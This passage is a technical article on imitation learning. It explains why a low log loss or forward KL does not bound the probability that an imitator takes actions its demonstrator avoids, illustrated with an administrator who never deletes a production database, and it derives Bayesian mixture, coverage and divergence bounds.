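# Bayesian mixture dominance and the missing upper bound in log-loss imitation learning

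## Demonstrators, imitators and the two directions of error

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from a record of another agent's actions. The other agent is called the demonstrator (or the expert, mentor or trusted policy), and the system is called the imitator. The imitator gets no reward signal, only situations and the actions the demonstrator chose in them. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) count self-driving cars, robot control and game-playing programs among the applications, and use the same framework to study language models, which learn to continue text.

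Imitation learning has a reputation for safety. The argument is that if the demonstrator never does B, some behavior we want to rule out, and the imitator predicts the demonstrator well, then the imitator will almost never do B. Cohen and Hutter (2020) came close to this argument in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They wrote that an imitator, given its aim, should "mostly only act in the way the mentor would", but added that its formal guarantee might be weaker than their proposed agent's. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says imitation has safety benefits because it aims only at outputs from safe humans. The boldest version of the argument concerns human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity, and explain why they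 think each one is flawed.

Those papers contain more than the short argument, whose last step can fail. An imitator's prediction score depends on the probability it gave to each action the demonstrator took. Since the demonstrator never does B, the score never directly tests the probability the imitator gave to B. Probability on B lowers the score only by leaving less for the actions the demonstrator does take, so putting one per cent on B lowers it by about one per cent. An imitator can therefore predict very well and still do B once in a hundred tries. Whether a particular imitator does so depends on how its makers built it, which the two premises don't specify.

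### Policies, histories and events

A history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. A policy assigns a probability to each available action after every history. For a language model, the history is the prompt plus the text produced so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The demonstrator's policy is d and the imitator's is m, so m(a|h) is the probability that the imitator takes action a after history h. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) lets a policy depend on the whole history, so a demonstrator who grows cautious after a bad morning still has a single policy.

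An event is a set of histories, such as all those in which the agent takes a certain action at a certain moment, or all those that end in a certain outcome. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of all life histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Let p = d(B) be the probability of an event B when the demonstrator acts, and let b = m(B) be its probability when the imitator acts in the same environment. B is an avoided event if p is zero or very small, and the safety question is how large b can be in that case.

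The running example is a systems administrator who responds to faults in a company's software by restarting the service half the time and rolling back the latest release the other half. The administrator could also delete the production database but never does.

### Log loss and maximum likelihood

An imitator's log loss on one recorded action is −ln m(a|h), where a is the action the demonstrator took. The loss is 0 if the imitator assigned that action a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.6 for 0.01, and infinite for zero. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

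Maximum likelihood is an older name for the same criterion. The likelihood of a record under m is the product of the probabilities m gave to the successive actions. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the policy with the highest likelihood also has the lowest total log loss. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat next-token prediction, the first stage in training a language model, as a special case of maximum likelihood. Roboticists use the name behavioural cloning for imitation by maximum likelihood, and *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) still presents it as the popular choice.

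What does a low average log loss establish? Fix a history and let the demonstrator choose. The average log loss of m is −Σ d(a) ln m(a). Subtracting Σ d(a) ln d(a) and adding it back splits this into two parts:

average log loss = −Σ d(a) ln d(a) + Σ d(a) ln( d(a) / m(a) ) = H(d) + KL(d||m)

H(d) is the demonstrator's entropy, which is the expected log loss of the demonstrator's own probabilities. For the administrator it is ln 2 (0.693 nats), because no prediction of a fair coin has a lower expected log loss. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, attributes this minimum to information missing from the input, so it remains even with a perfect model. Training the imitator can lower only the second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(d||m).

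In practice people rarely know how much of a given log loss is entropy and how much is divergence. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted curves to the losses of models of many sizes, then took the level at which a curve flattens as the entropy and the rest as the divergence. This worked for small images, but for natural language they could not get a meaningful estimate of the entropy. Chen and colleagues point out that the formula for KL(d||m) contains d, which is unknown, so one can estimate the log loss and use it as an upper bound on the divergence, but usually cannot estimate the divergence itself. The exception is when the demonstrator is itself a model whose probabilities one can read off.

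### Forward and reverse KL

KL is not symmetric, and the whole difficulty lies in that asymmetry. Both directions average the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, and they differ in whose actions supply the average:

forward KL = KL(d||m) = Σ d(a) ln( d(a) / m(a) )

reverse KL = KL(m||d) = Σ m(a) ln( m(a) / d(a) )

The names are standard in the field. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) uses them, identifies behavioural cloning with the forward direction, and proposes a method that minimises the reverse.

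One possible imitator of the administrator gives probability 0.495 each to a restart and a rollback, and 0.01 to deleting the database. Each sum has three terms, and by the usual convention a term with weight zero counts as zero.

| Action | d | m | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.495) = 0.0050 | 0.495 · ln(0.495/0.5) = −0.0050 |
| Roll back | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.0050 | −0.0050 |
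| Delete | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 · ln(0.01/0) = ∞ |
| Total | 1 | 1 | about 0.01 nats | infinite |

Training acts on the forward column, to which the deletion row contributes nothing. The imitator's average log loss is 0.703 nats, while a perfect imitator's would be 0.693. Fresh data from the administrator would not expose the problem either, because it would contain no deletions. Yet over a hundred independent faults, this imitator has a 63% chance of deleting the database at least once.

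The infinity in the last column comes entirely from the exact zero in d. If the administrator instead deletes the database once in a billion faults, reverse KL is finite, at about 0.15 nats. That looks modest, but the imitator still deletes the database ten million times as often as the administrator. A finite reverse KL therefore does not prove that the imitator is restrained, and the size of the divergence also matters. Other divergences react differently.

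An imitator that always restarts has a finite reverse KL, 0.69 nats, because it never does anything the administrator would not do. Its forward KL is infinite because it gives probability zero to rollbacks, which the administrator performs half the time. Forward KL is large when the imitator leaves out something the demonstrator does, and reverse KL is large when the imitator adds something the demonstrator avoids. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports the same contrast for fitted policies: forward KL tends to give behaviour that averages over everything in the demonstrations, which can be dangerous, so researchers often argue for reverse KL.

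Cohen and colleagues observe in the 2024 paper that when a model learns to imitate a trusted policy, one can typically expect only a small forward KL, not a small reverse KL. If the imitator has some positive probability of taking an action in a situation the record does not cover, there may be a possible demonstrator who is consistent with the whole record but would never take that action. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) uses this observation to show that, in the worst case, the reverse KL is infinite for every learner. This does not show that a particular imitator of a particular person is unsafe, but a guarantee about reverse KL requires an extra assumption or a learner that may decline to act.

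Log loss in training averages over the histories that the demonstrator produced, but an imitator at work meets the histories that its own actions produce. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that a policy with low error on the first kind may have a large error on the second. For example, if an administrator never makes a certain mistake, the training data won't show the imitator how that administrator would fix it.

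### Why an imitator gives an avoided action any probability

Some imitators copy the absence of deletions. If the learner can set the probability of deletion freely, maximum likelihood on a record without deletions sets it to exactly zero. But such a record is weak evidence that the true probability is zero. An administrator who deletes the database once in a thousand faults has about a 61% chance of handling 500 faults without a deletion, and for that administrator an estimate of zero makes the forward KL infinite. Chen and colleagues work through this case with a biased coin. To avoid infinite log loss, a learner has to give some probability to rare actions that may be missing from the record, and this also gives probability to actions the demonstrator avoids.

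Bayesian inference gives the learner a rule for hedging among a list of candidate demonstrators. The learner first gives each candidate a prior weight, which expresses how plausible that candidate is before any data. The weights sum to 1. Each time the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. These new weights are called posterior weights. To predict the next action, the learner averages the candidates' probabilities using the current weights. This weighted average is the Bayesian mixture, ξ.

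Suppose two candidates each have a prior weight of one half. The careful one is the true administrator, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the careless one is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The mixture initially gives deletion a probability of 0.05. Each recorded restart or rollback multiplies the careful candidate's weight by 0.5 and the careless candidate's by 0.45, so the ratio of careless to careful weight falls by a tenth. After 10 recorded actions, the careless candidate's posterior weight is 0.26 and the mixture gives deletion a probability of 0.026. After 21, the weight is just under 0.1 and the mixture is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) to three decimals, which is the imitator in the table. After 50, the probability of deletion is about 0.0005, and it keeps falling as more actions are recorded but never reaches zero.

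That decline occurs only if the candidates disagree about situations in the record. If the careless candidate instead differed from the careful one only during power failures, and the record contained none, both candidates would give the same probability to every recorded action and the weights would stay at one half. In the first power failure, the mixture would give deletion a probability of 0.05, however long the record was. This would happen even though the true administrator is one of the candidates (the assumption called realizability). Cohen and colleagues describe this in terms of humility, arguing that in a novel setting a Bayesian imitator must give real credence to many actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to exclude them.

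Averaging protects the imitator against omissions. The true demonstrator's weighted probability is one term of the average, so ξ gives any sequence x a probability of at least w(d)·d(x), where w(d) is the demonstrator's prior weight. This inequality is called dominance. The other candidates can only add to that term, and nothing prevents them from adding probability to deletion.

### Additive and multiplicative bounds

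A guarantee for an avoided event has to put an upper bound on b. The bound can be additive (b ≤ p + c for some fixed c) or multiplicative (b ≤ C·p for some fixed C). The two hardly differ for common events. With c = 0.01 and C = 2, if the demonstrator causes an event 1% of the time, the imitator may cause it up to 2% of the time under either bound.

When p is one in a billion, the additive bound still allows the event a probability slightly over 1%, while the multiplicative bound allows two in a billion. Over a million independent decisions, that means up to about 10,000 expected occurrences under the additive bound and 0.002 under the multiplicative one. If p is zero, the multiplicative bound is also zero, but the additive bound is still 1%.

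Cohen and colleagues explained why this matters in the 2022 paper. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of some misfortunes, but they keep the probability of most devastating events below 1%. An event's rarity under human control is therefore some evidence of how bad it would be, so a rise from 1% to 2% should worry us far less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. If the demonstrator's probability is exactly zero, there may be, in their words, "an arbitrarily good reason for that". The argument is a heuristic, because many things that people never do are harmless. It is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) lists several that a software agent could take in a single unlucky run, including deleting a production database and making an irreversible financial transaction.

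Much of the theory of imitation learning implicitly uses the additive kind. Foster and colleagues, for example, judge an imitator by how far its expected total reward falls below the demonstrator's, where total reward lies between 0 and R. An extra probability c of the worst possible outcome then lowers expected reward by at most c·R. This measure is sensible when R bounds a game score or the distance a simulated robot walks, but poor when nobody can name an R that covers the worst case.

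An additive bound would be enough if c were very small, say one in a billion, but log loss cannot provide precise enough evidence for such a bound. If the demonstrator never does B, the log loss of an imitator that does B once in a billion times can exceed the demonstrator's entropy by only a billionth of a nat. Certifying such a c from log loss would therefore require measuring the loss to nine decimal places and knowing the demonstrator's entropy just as precisely.

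## What mixtures and log-loss training guarantee

### Dominance over every candidate

Dominance follows in one line from the definition of the Bayesian mixture, because no term of the sum is negative. With ν standing for a candidate and w(ν) for its prior weight,

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x) ≥ w(d)·d(x)

Summing both sides over all the sequences in an event B gives b ≥ w(d)·p, so dominance holds for events as well as single sequences.

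Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* states the inequality for every candidate in the class, not only the true one. The careless candidate in the administrator example has a prior weight of 0.5 and gives deletion a probability of 0.1. Dominance therefore guarantees that the mixture's first action is a deletion with probability at least 0.05, even if the real administrator is not careless.

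The approach goes back to Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). One of his models was Bayesian, with prior probabilities that depend on the length of the input a universal Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) needs to produce the sequence. He warned in the abstract that the paper had few rigorous results. Hutter cites Solomonoff's 1978 paper for a proof that such a mixture converges to the truth for sequences of two symbols, and his own later work for a proof covering any finite number of symbols.

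### A fixed total over the whole run

Dominance implies that d(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w(d) for every sequence. Taking logarithms and averaging over the sequences the demonstrator produces gives

KL(d||ξ) = Σ d(x) ln( d(x)/ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/w(d))

The length of the sequence does not appear on the right-hand side. The derivation still holds if the environment responds to the actions. The history then also contains observations, but their probabilities are the same whoever acts, so they cancel in the ratio.

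Log probabilities add up over the steps, so the total splits into one term per step:

KL(d||ξ) = Σ_t E[ KL( d(·|h_t) || ξ(·|h_t) ) ] ≤ ln(1/w(d))

Here h_t is the history before step t, and E averages over the histories the demonstrator produces. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives this derivation line by line.

Suppose w(d) = 2^-100. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit of description length gives this weight to a demonstrator whose shortest description takes 100 bits. Hutter defends this choice of prior with an argument from Occam's razor. The total expected divergence is then at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69.3 nats, however many times the demonstrator acts. Over a million actions, the average is less than 0.00007 nats per action. The expected number of actions at which the per-step divergence exceeds 0.01 nats is at most about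 6,930, because each such action contributes more than 0.01 nats to the total.

Describing a person takes far more than a hundred bits. Each bit of description adds 0.69 nats to the bound, so a demonstrator who takes a million bits to describe has a bound of about 693,000 nats. This bound still doesn't grow with the length of the run, but the average per action is small only over a very long run.

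The bound also does not restrict when the errors occur. In the version of the example where the careless candidate differs from the careful one only during power failures, the mixture's error is exactly zero at every step until the first power failure, which may come after ten years. At that step the error is 0.051 nats. A long period of perfect prediction therefore does not rule out later errors.

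Hutter shows that a similar bound holds when the true demonstrator d is not among the candidates. If some candidate's forward KL from d stays below a constant c over the whole run, the total is at most ln(1/w) + c, where w is now that candidate's weight. Such a candidate may still do things that the demonstrator never does, because closeness is measured by forward KL.

### The floor after a particular history

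An imitator in use has to predict the next action after some history h, so the conditional form of dominance matters more in practice. The mixture's next-step prediction is an average that uses posterior weights, and the same one-line argument applies:

ξ(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h)·ν(a|h) ≥ w(d|h)·d(a|h), where w(d|h) = w(d)·d(h)/ξ(h)

After ten recorded actions, the careful administrator's posterior weight is 0.74. The lower bound on the mixture's probability of a restart is 0.74 · 0.5 = 0.37, and the actual probability is 0.487. For deletion, the lower bound is 0.74 · 0 = 0, and the actual probability is 0.026. When d(a|h) is zero, the inequality guarantees only that the mixture's probability is not negative.

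Because probabilities sum to one, a lower bound on the probability of some actions also gives an upper bound on the rest. The actions that the demonstrator takes receive at least w(d|h) in total, so the actions it avoids receive at most 1 − w(d|h). In the example, that limit is 0.26, ten times the actual value. At the start of a run with w(d) = 2^-100, the limit is within 10^-30 of 1.

With more data, the difference between the mixture's and the demonstrator's probabilities shrinks, but only along the demonstrator's histories. Hutter proves that the expected sum of the squared differences between ξ(a|h) and d(a|h) is also at most ln(1/w(d)). The difference therefore goes to zero as the run goes on, for every next action, including those the demonstrator avoids. For the actions the demonstrator actually takes, the ratio ξ/d also goes to 1. For other actions, *Convergence and Loss Bounds for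 Bayesian Sequence Prediction* concludes that "no statement is possible" about the ratio, because the true probability may itself approach zero. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* repeats the caveat. After 50 recorded actions, the mixture's probability of deletion is within 0.0005 of the demonstrator's, but the ratio is still infinite because the demonstrator's probability is zero.

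### A ceiling that holds only where the demonstrator goes

There is one genuine ceiling, and at first sight it looks like the multiplicative bound that safety needs. Let R(h) = ξ(h)/d(h) be the ratio of the probabilities that the mixture and the demonstrator give to the whole history so far. Before anything happens, R is 1. Now let the demonstrator choose the next action. The expected value of the new ratio is

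Σ d(a|h) · ξ(ha)/d(ha) = Σ ξ(ha)/d(h) ≤ ξ(h)/d(h)

where ha is the history h followed by the action a, and both sums run only over the actions to which d gives positive probability. So R never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits how high it can climb. A supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

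To prove this, we stop R the first time it reaches 1/δ. Its expected value when stopped is still at most 1. If R reached 1/δ with probability greater than δ, those cases alone would contribute more than δ · (1/δ) = 1 to the expected value, which is impossible.

Hence, if the demonstrator acts, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ξ(h) ≤ d(h)/δ at every step

With δ = 0.01, there is a 99% chance that the mixture never gives the history more than 100 times the probability the demonstrator gives it. This helps with the floor in the previous subsection because the demonstrator's posterior weight is w(d)/R(h), so with the same 99% chance it never falls below a hundredth of its prior value.

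The ceiling does not limit how much probability the mixture gives to avoided actions, because a history drawn from d does not contain them. On average, R shrinks at each step by a fraction exactly equal to the probability that the mixture gives to these actions. A mixture that gives them more probability therefore meets the ceiling more easily.

In the original administrator example, R after n actions is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9^n, which falls from 1 towards 0.5 and so never exceeds 1. The mixture assigns the remaining probability, 1 − R, to histories that contain a deletion. For n = 50, the mixture's prior probability for those histories is 0.497, and the demonstrator's is zero.

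The bound is no more useful for events that are merely rare. If p is smaller than δ, the whole event can fall within the exception allowed by "with probability at least 1 − δ". If δ is smaller than p, the bound holds for some of the event's histories, but summing d(h)/δ over the event gives p/δ, which is greater than 1.

### Maximum likelihood has no such floor

The results so far depend on averaging over candidate policies. Maximum likelihood instead picks a single policy, which may assign zero probability to something the demonstrator does. In the biased-coin example of Chen and colleagues, heads come up with a small probability p*. If n tosses contain no heads, maximum likelihood estimates the probability of heads as zero, and the forward KL is infinite. This has a positive probability of happening for every n, so the expected forward KL is also infinite.

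An infinite divergence overstates what has gone wrong, because the learner has lost only an event that hardly ever happens. Chen and colleagues propose a measure that reflects this, the coverage profile:

Cov_N(d||m) = the probability, when the demonstrator acts, of a response y with d(y)/m(y) ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of the demonstrator's behaviour that the imitator makes at least N times rarer, so lower is better. The administrator deletes the database once in a thousand faults. If the imitator learns from 500 faults with no deletion and an even split between the other two actions, Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N above 1. For the coin, either the record is long enough that the estimate is at least half of p*, or p* is so small that counting all of it adds little to Cov_N. In both cases, Cov_N is at most of order ln(1/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

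Engineers want good coverage because training on a demonstrator's record is usually only the first stage. In best-of-N sampling, a model draws N responses and a reward function picks the best one. If the imitator makes a good response a thousand times rarer than the demonstrator did, it needs about a thousand times as many draws to find it. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. Reinforcement learning from a reward faces a similar problem, since it has to try a response before it can reinforce it, though they note that the minimal condition there is unknown. An optimiser can also reinforce any other response the imitator can produce, including one the demonstrator avoids.

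### From log loss to coverage

Low forward KL implies some coverage. Write r for d(y)/m(y) and consider the function ln r − 1 + 1/r, which is never negative and increases once r passes 1. Averaged over the demonstrator's responses, ln r gives the forward KL and 1/r gives at most 1, so the average of the whole function is at most KL(d||m). Whenever r ≥ N, the function is larger than ln N − 1, which equals ln(N/e). Therefore, for N greater than e,

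Cov_N(d||m) ≤ KL(d||m) / ln(N/e)

With a forward KL of 0.1 nats and N = 1,000, at most 1.7% of the demonstrator's responses are at least a thousand times rarer under the imitator. The bound is much weaker for long sequences. With a KL of 69.3 nats, it drops below 1 only when N exceeds about 10^30. For the mixture, the bound adds nothing to dominance, which already guarantees that Cov_N is zero for N above 2^100, also about 10^30.

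Language models normally produce long responses, and Chen and colleagues show that forward KL on long responses can be large even after good training. They construct a one-parameter class of models for which any learner that must choose a single member of the class has, with probability at least 1/4, a forward KL of at least (sequence length)/(4n) after n examples. A learner that keeps updating while it generates can avoid this lower bound. They prove this for a learner that takes a small training step after every token, and the Bayesian mixture also updates at every step.

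Their main theorem shows that maximum likelihood achieves better coverage than its forward KL suggests. Let K(ε) be the number of reference models needed so that every model in the class is within ε of one of them in log-probability, on every response. If the class contains the demonstrator and N is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors,

Cov_N(d||m) ≤ (1/ln N) · ( ln K(ε)/n + ε ) + ( ln K(c·ln N) + ln(1/δ) )/n

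for the best choice of ε, where c is a constant. The first term shrinks as N grows, so severe omissions are rarer than mild ones. The second covers behaviour that is missing from the record, as with the coin, and counts models only at a very coarse resolution. The sequence length does not appear explicitly in either term. The name "coverage principle" refers to this effect: coverage improves with data faster than log loss does. They also construct cases in which maximum likelihood can do no better than each term.

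The proof works by elimination. Each time a model gives a recorded response 1/N of the probability the true demonstrator gives it, the model's log-likelihood falls by ln N relative to the demonstrator's. A model that frequently underestimates responses this way has a lower likelihood than the demonstrator, so it cannot be the maximum-likelihood choice. Chen and colleagues stress that the argument is one-sided and does not provide the upper bound that safety requires. Only responses in the demonstrator's record can eliminate a model, so the argument does not rule out models that give too much probability to responses the demonstrator avoided.

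### The graph experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the difference between log loss and coverage on small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that had to find a path through a layered graph in which some nodes are dead ends. Several paths may be valid, and the demonstrator picks one by a rule that depends on the whole graph.

In their first experiment, each graph has eight layers of four nodes between start and finish. Two of the layers offer a choice of two usable nodes, so there are four valid paths. When there is a choice, the demonstrator in 90% of the graphs picks the odd-numbered node in an odd layer and the even-numbered node in an even layer. In the other 10%, it follows the opposite rule. A feature of the graph reveals which rule applies, but that feature is too complicated for the network to learn. They trained the network for 200,000 steps on a balanced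 mixture of three kinds of graph, then 50,000 steps on the 90/10 mixture.

During the second stage, forward KL fell steadily, while the coverage profile first improved and then got worse. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of graph and gives the two candidate paths a probability of 0.5 each. Its forward KL is 0.693 nats, and the correct path is always half as likely as it should be. If the network moves to 0.9 and 0.1, in line with the training data, forward KL drops to 0.325 nats. But in a tenth of the graphs, the correct path is now only a tenth as likely as it should be, so Cov_5 rises from 0 to 0.1.

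They also tested how well forward KL and coverage predicted the success of saved versions of the network with best-of-N sampling. The two predicted success about equally well for small N, and coverage was the better predictor for large N. Coverage depends on the demonstrator's unknown probabilities, so they selected a version by a tournament. One version beats another on a recorded response if it gives that response at least N times as much probability. They kept the version that its strongest rival beat least often. This picked better versions for best-of-N than choosing the lowest forward KL did.

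The second experiment varied the length of the path, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers and 16 repetitions of training. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was valid. In another 5%, half the layers offered a choice and the rule was too hard to learn. In the last 1%, the demonstrator chose at random among 16 paths. The final forward KL rose in proportion to the length, while the final coverage did not depend on it. The 5% of graphs with the hard rule can account for both results. Guessing evenly among their 16, 256 or 4,096 valid paths adds 0.14, 0.28 or 0.42 nats to the forward KL, but these graphs can never add more than 0.05 to the coverage profile.

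These experiments use small networks on an artificial task designed to bring out the contrast. They support the claim that coverage measures something useful that average log loss can miss. They don't bear on restraint, because the coverage profile, like forward KL, compares probabilities only on actions the demonstrator takes. The imitator that deletes the database 1% of the time has a ratio d/m of at most 1.01 for every action the administrator takes, so its coverage is perfect for any N above that. An imitator that deletes the database half the time, restarts a quarter of the time, and rolls back a quarter of the time still has perfect coverage for every N above 2.

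### Spreading probability on purpose

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, treat the zero probabilities that maximum likelihood assigns as a defect and remove them. They study robots that first imitate human demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. They want m(a|s) ≥ γ·d(a|s) for every action a in every state s, with γ as large as possible. This inequality has the same form as dominance, with γ in place of the posterior weight.

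Standard behavioural cloning can fail this test for every γ above zero. In the setting analysed, which has finitely many states and actions, the cloned policy copies the observed frequencies. For any ε up to 1/8, there are a demonstrator and two environments in which a policy cloned from fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations has at least an even chance of omitting an action without which no policy comes within ε of the demonstrator's reward. Practice with the cloned policy doesn't repair this, because it never tries the missing action.

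Adding a little random noise everywhere would restore the missing actions, but it also disturbs states in which the demonstrator's habits are clear. To keep the performance guarantee of standard cloning, the noise has to shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, and γ shrinks with it. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead average over all the demonstrators who could have produced the record, starting from a uniform prior. For a state that occurs T(s) times in the record, in T(s,a) of which the demonstrator chose a, this Bayesian mixture gives

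m(a|s) = ( T(s,a) + 1 ) / ( T(s) + A )

where A is the number of available actions. With three actions and no recorded deletion, the probability of deletion is 1/503 after 500 faults and 1/5 after two. The method then blends this mixture, with a small weight, into the standard cloned policy. The result has the same performance guarantee as standard cloning, up to a constant, and γ is roughly 1/(A + L) for an episode of L steps, at least for actions that the demonstrator takes with probability below about 1/A. They also prove that no method with the same performance guarantee can push γ much above 1/A.

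In a state that is missing from the record, the formula gives each action equal probability, so deletion gets one third. Standard cloning is no safer there, because it has no frequencies to copy and Wagenmaker and colleagues define it to choose uniformly in such states. In this model, maximum likelihood gives zero probability to actions the demonstrator never took only in states that the demonstrator has visited.

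Robot movements are continuous, so the practical version instead estimates uncertainty by training many predictors on resampled copies of the demonstrations and measuring how much they disagree in each state. It then adds noise of that size to the demonstrated actions before training the final policy. The comparison below covers 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the Libero benchmark. For best-of-N, the researchers used the robot's trial runs of each task to train an estimate of each action's value. The robot then sampled several actions at every step and took the one with the highest estimate.

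| Success rate on 16 Libero tasks | Standard cloning | Cloning with uniform noise | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 22.2% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| Best-of-N after 1,000 trial runs | 33.1% | 43.1% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-N after 2,000 trial runs | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

A real robot arm showed the same pattern after ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. With best-of-N, standard cloning improved from 3 successes in 20 attempts to 5, and posterior cloning from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, standard cloning improved from 2 to 10 and posterior cloning from 4 to 16. Twenty attempts per condition is a small sample, but the simulated results are consistent with these.

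All these figures measure task success, so they don't show how often the extra spread led to movements a human operator would have avoided. One visual comparison is mildly reassuring. On a task with a bowl and a drawer, posterior cloning varied its movements mostly around the bowl, while uniform noise also made the robot handle an irrelevant plate.

Wagenmaker and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. On a simulated lifting task, they used one policy to make the trial runs and another to propose actions afterwards. The success rate was 68.1% with standard cloning in both roles, 82.7% when posterior cloning replaced it only for the proposals, and 29.4% when posterior cloning replaced it only for the trial runs. The gain therefore came from having a wider range of actions to choose from when acting, and the robot chose among them using only the value estimate.

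## Computing how much probability an avoided action can receive

### The cap for an event the demonstrator never causes

Suppose the demonstrator never causes B, so p = 0, and the imitator's forward KL is at most ε. Every outcome x that the demonstrator can produce lies outside B, so the imitator gives those outcomes at most 1 − b in total. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

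KL(d||m) = −Σ d(x) ln( m(x)/d(x) ) ≥ −ln Σ m(x) ≥ −ln(1 − b)

where the sums run over the outcomes with d(x) > 0. Rearranging gives the cap:

b ≤ 1 − e^−ε

No lower cap follows from ε alone, because some imitators reach this one. If an imitator's probabilities are the demonstrator's multiplied by e^−ε, with the remaining 1 − e^−ε placed on B, the forward KL is exactly ε. The imitator that deletes the database 1% of the time has this form.

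| Forward KL, ε (nats) | Largest possible b |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 |
| 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 10^-6 | just under 10^-6 |

By the same formula, an otherwise perfect imitator that puts probability b on the avoided event B adds −ln(1 − b) nats to its expected log loss. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at every fault therefore adds a millionth of a nat per fault. The trivial error of assigning 50.1% instead of 50% to the administrator restarting the service adds twice as much.

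The KL must cover the same actions as the event. If the average excess loss is 10^-6 nats per action, the probability that the imitator deletes the database at one typical action is at most about one in a million. Over a million actions, the KL adds up to 1 nat, so the probability that the imitator deletes the database at some point is at most about 63%. An imitator that has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting it at every action reaches this bound.

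### Events the demonstrator causes rarely

When p is above zero, the procedure begins by merging all outcomes into two, B and everything else. Merging never increases a KL divergence, so

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − b) ) ≤ ε

The largest b that satisfies this inequality is the exact cap. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the inequality has no closed-form solution for b but can be solved numerically.

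People usually quote simpler and looser bounds. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. With that distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, as in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), the inequality gives

b ≤ p + √(ε/2)

Some authors use a total variation distance twice as large, running from 0 to 2, so a constant copied from another paper may need rescaling. Pinsker's bound is useless once ε reaches 2. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, b ≤ p + √(1 − e^−ε), always stays below p + 1, and it becomes tighter than Pinsker's above 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

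The other common route uses the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ ( √d(x) − √m(x) )²

which runs from 0 to 2 in this form (some authors halve it) and never exceeds KL(d||m). Merging outcomes cannot increase it either, so (√b − √p)² ≤ D², and hence

b ≤ (√p + D)² ≤ 2p + 2D²

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a looser version of the inequality, which for an event becomes b ≤ 3p + 4D². Foster and colleagues state a version with smaller constants, b ≤ 2p + D², but it can fail. When p = 0.1 and b = 0.5, D² can be as low as 0.21, which makes the right-hand side 0.41, less than b.

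With ε = 0.01 and D² = 0.01, the bounds compare as follows:

| p | Exact cap from KL | Pinsker | Hellinger, (√p + D)² | Exact cap ÷ p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.651 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 3.1 |
| 10^-9 | 0.00995 | 0.071 | 0.010 | about 10 million |
| 0 | 0.00995 | 0.071 | 0.010 | infinite |

Pinsker's bound is almost exact for an event with probability near 1/2, but seven times too high for an avoided event. Evaluators concerned with avoided events should therefore use the exact cap or the Hellinger bound.

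All of these bounds are additive, meaning that they include a term that does not shrink with p. The Hellinger bound acts as a multiplicative bound when p is above D², where it keeps b below 4p. When p is below D², the D² term dominates, and b can stay near D² however small p becomes. A sharper inequality would not remove the additive term, because the imitator constructed above assigns probability 1 − e^−ε to an event the demonstrator never causes.

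### The strongest guarantee for log loss

These formulas need a value for ε or D², which nobody can read off a training curve when the demonstrator's entropy is unknown. Foster and colleagues get one from the size of the record instead. They consider n recorded episodes, each H steps long, and a finite list Π of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator (realizability). The imitator is the candidate with the lowest total log loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the record,

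D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

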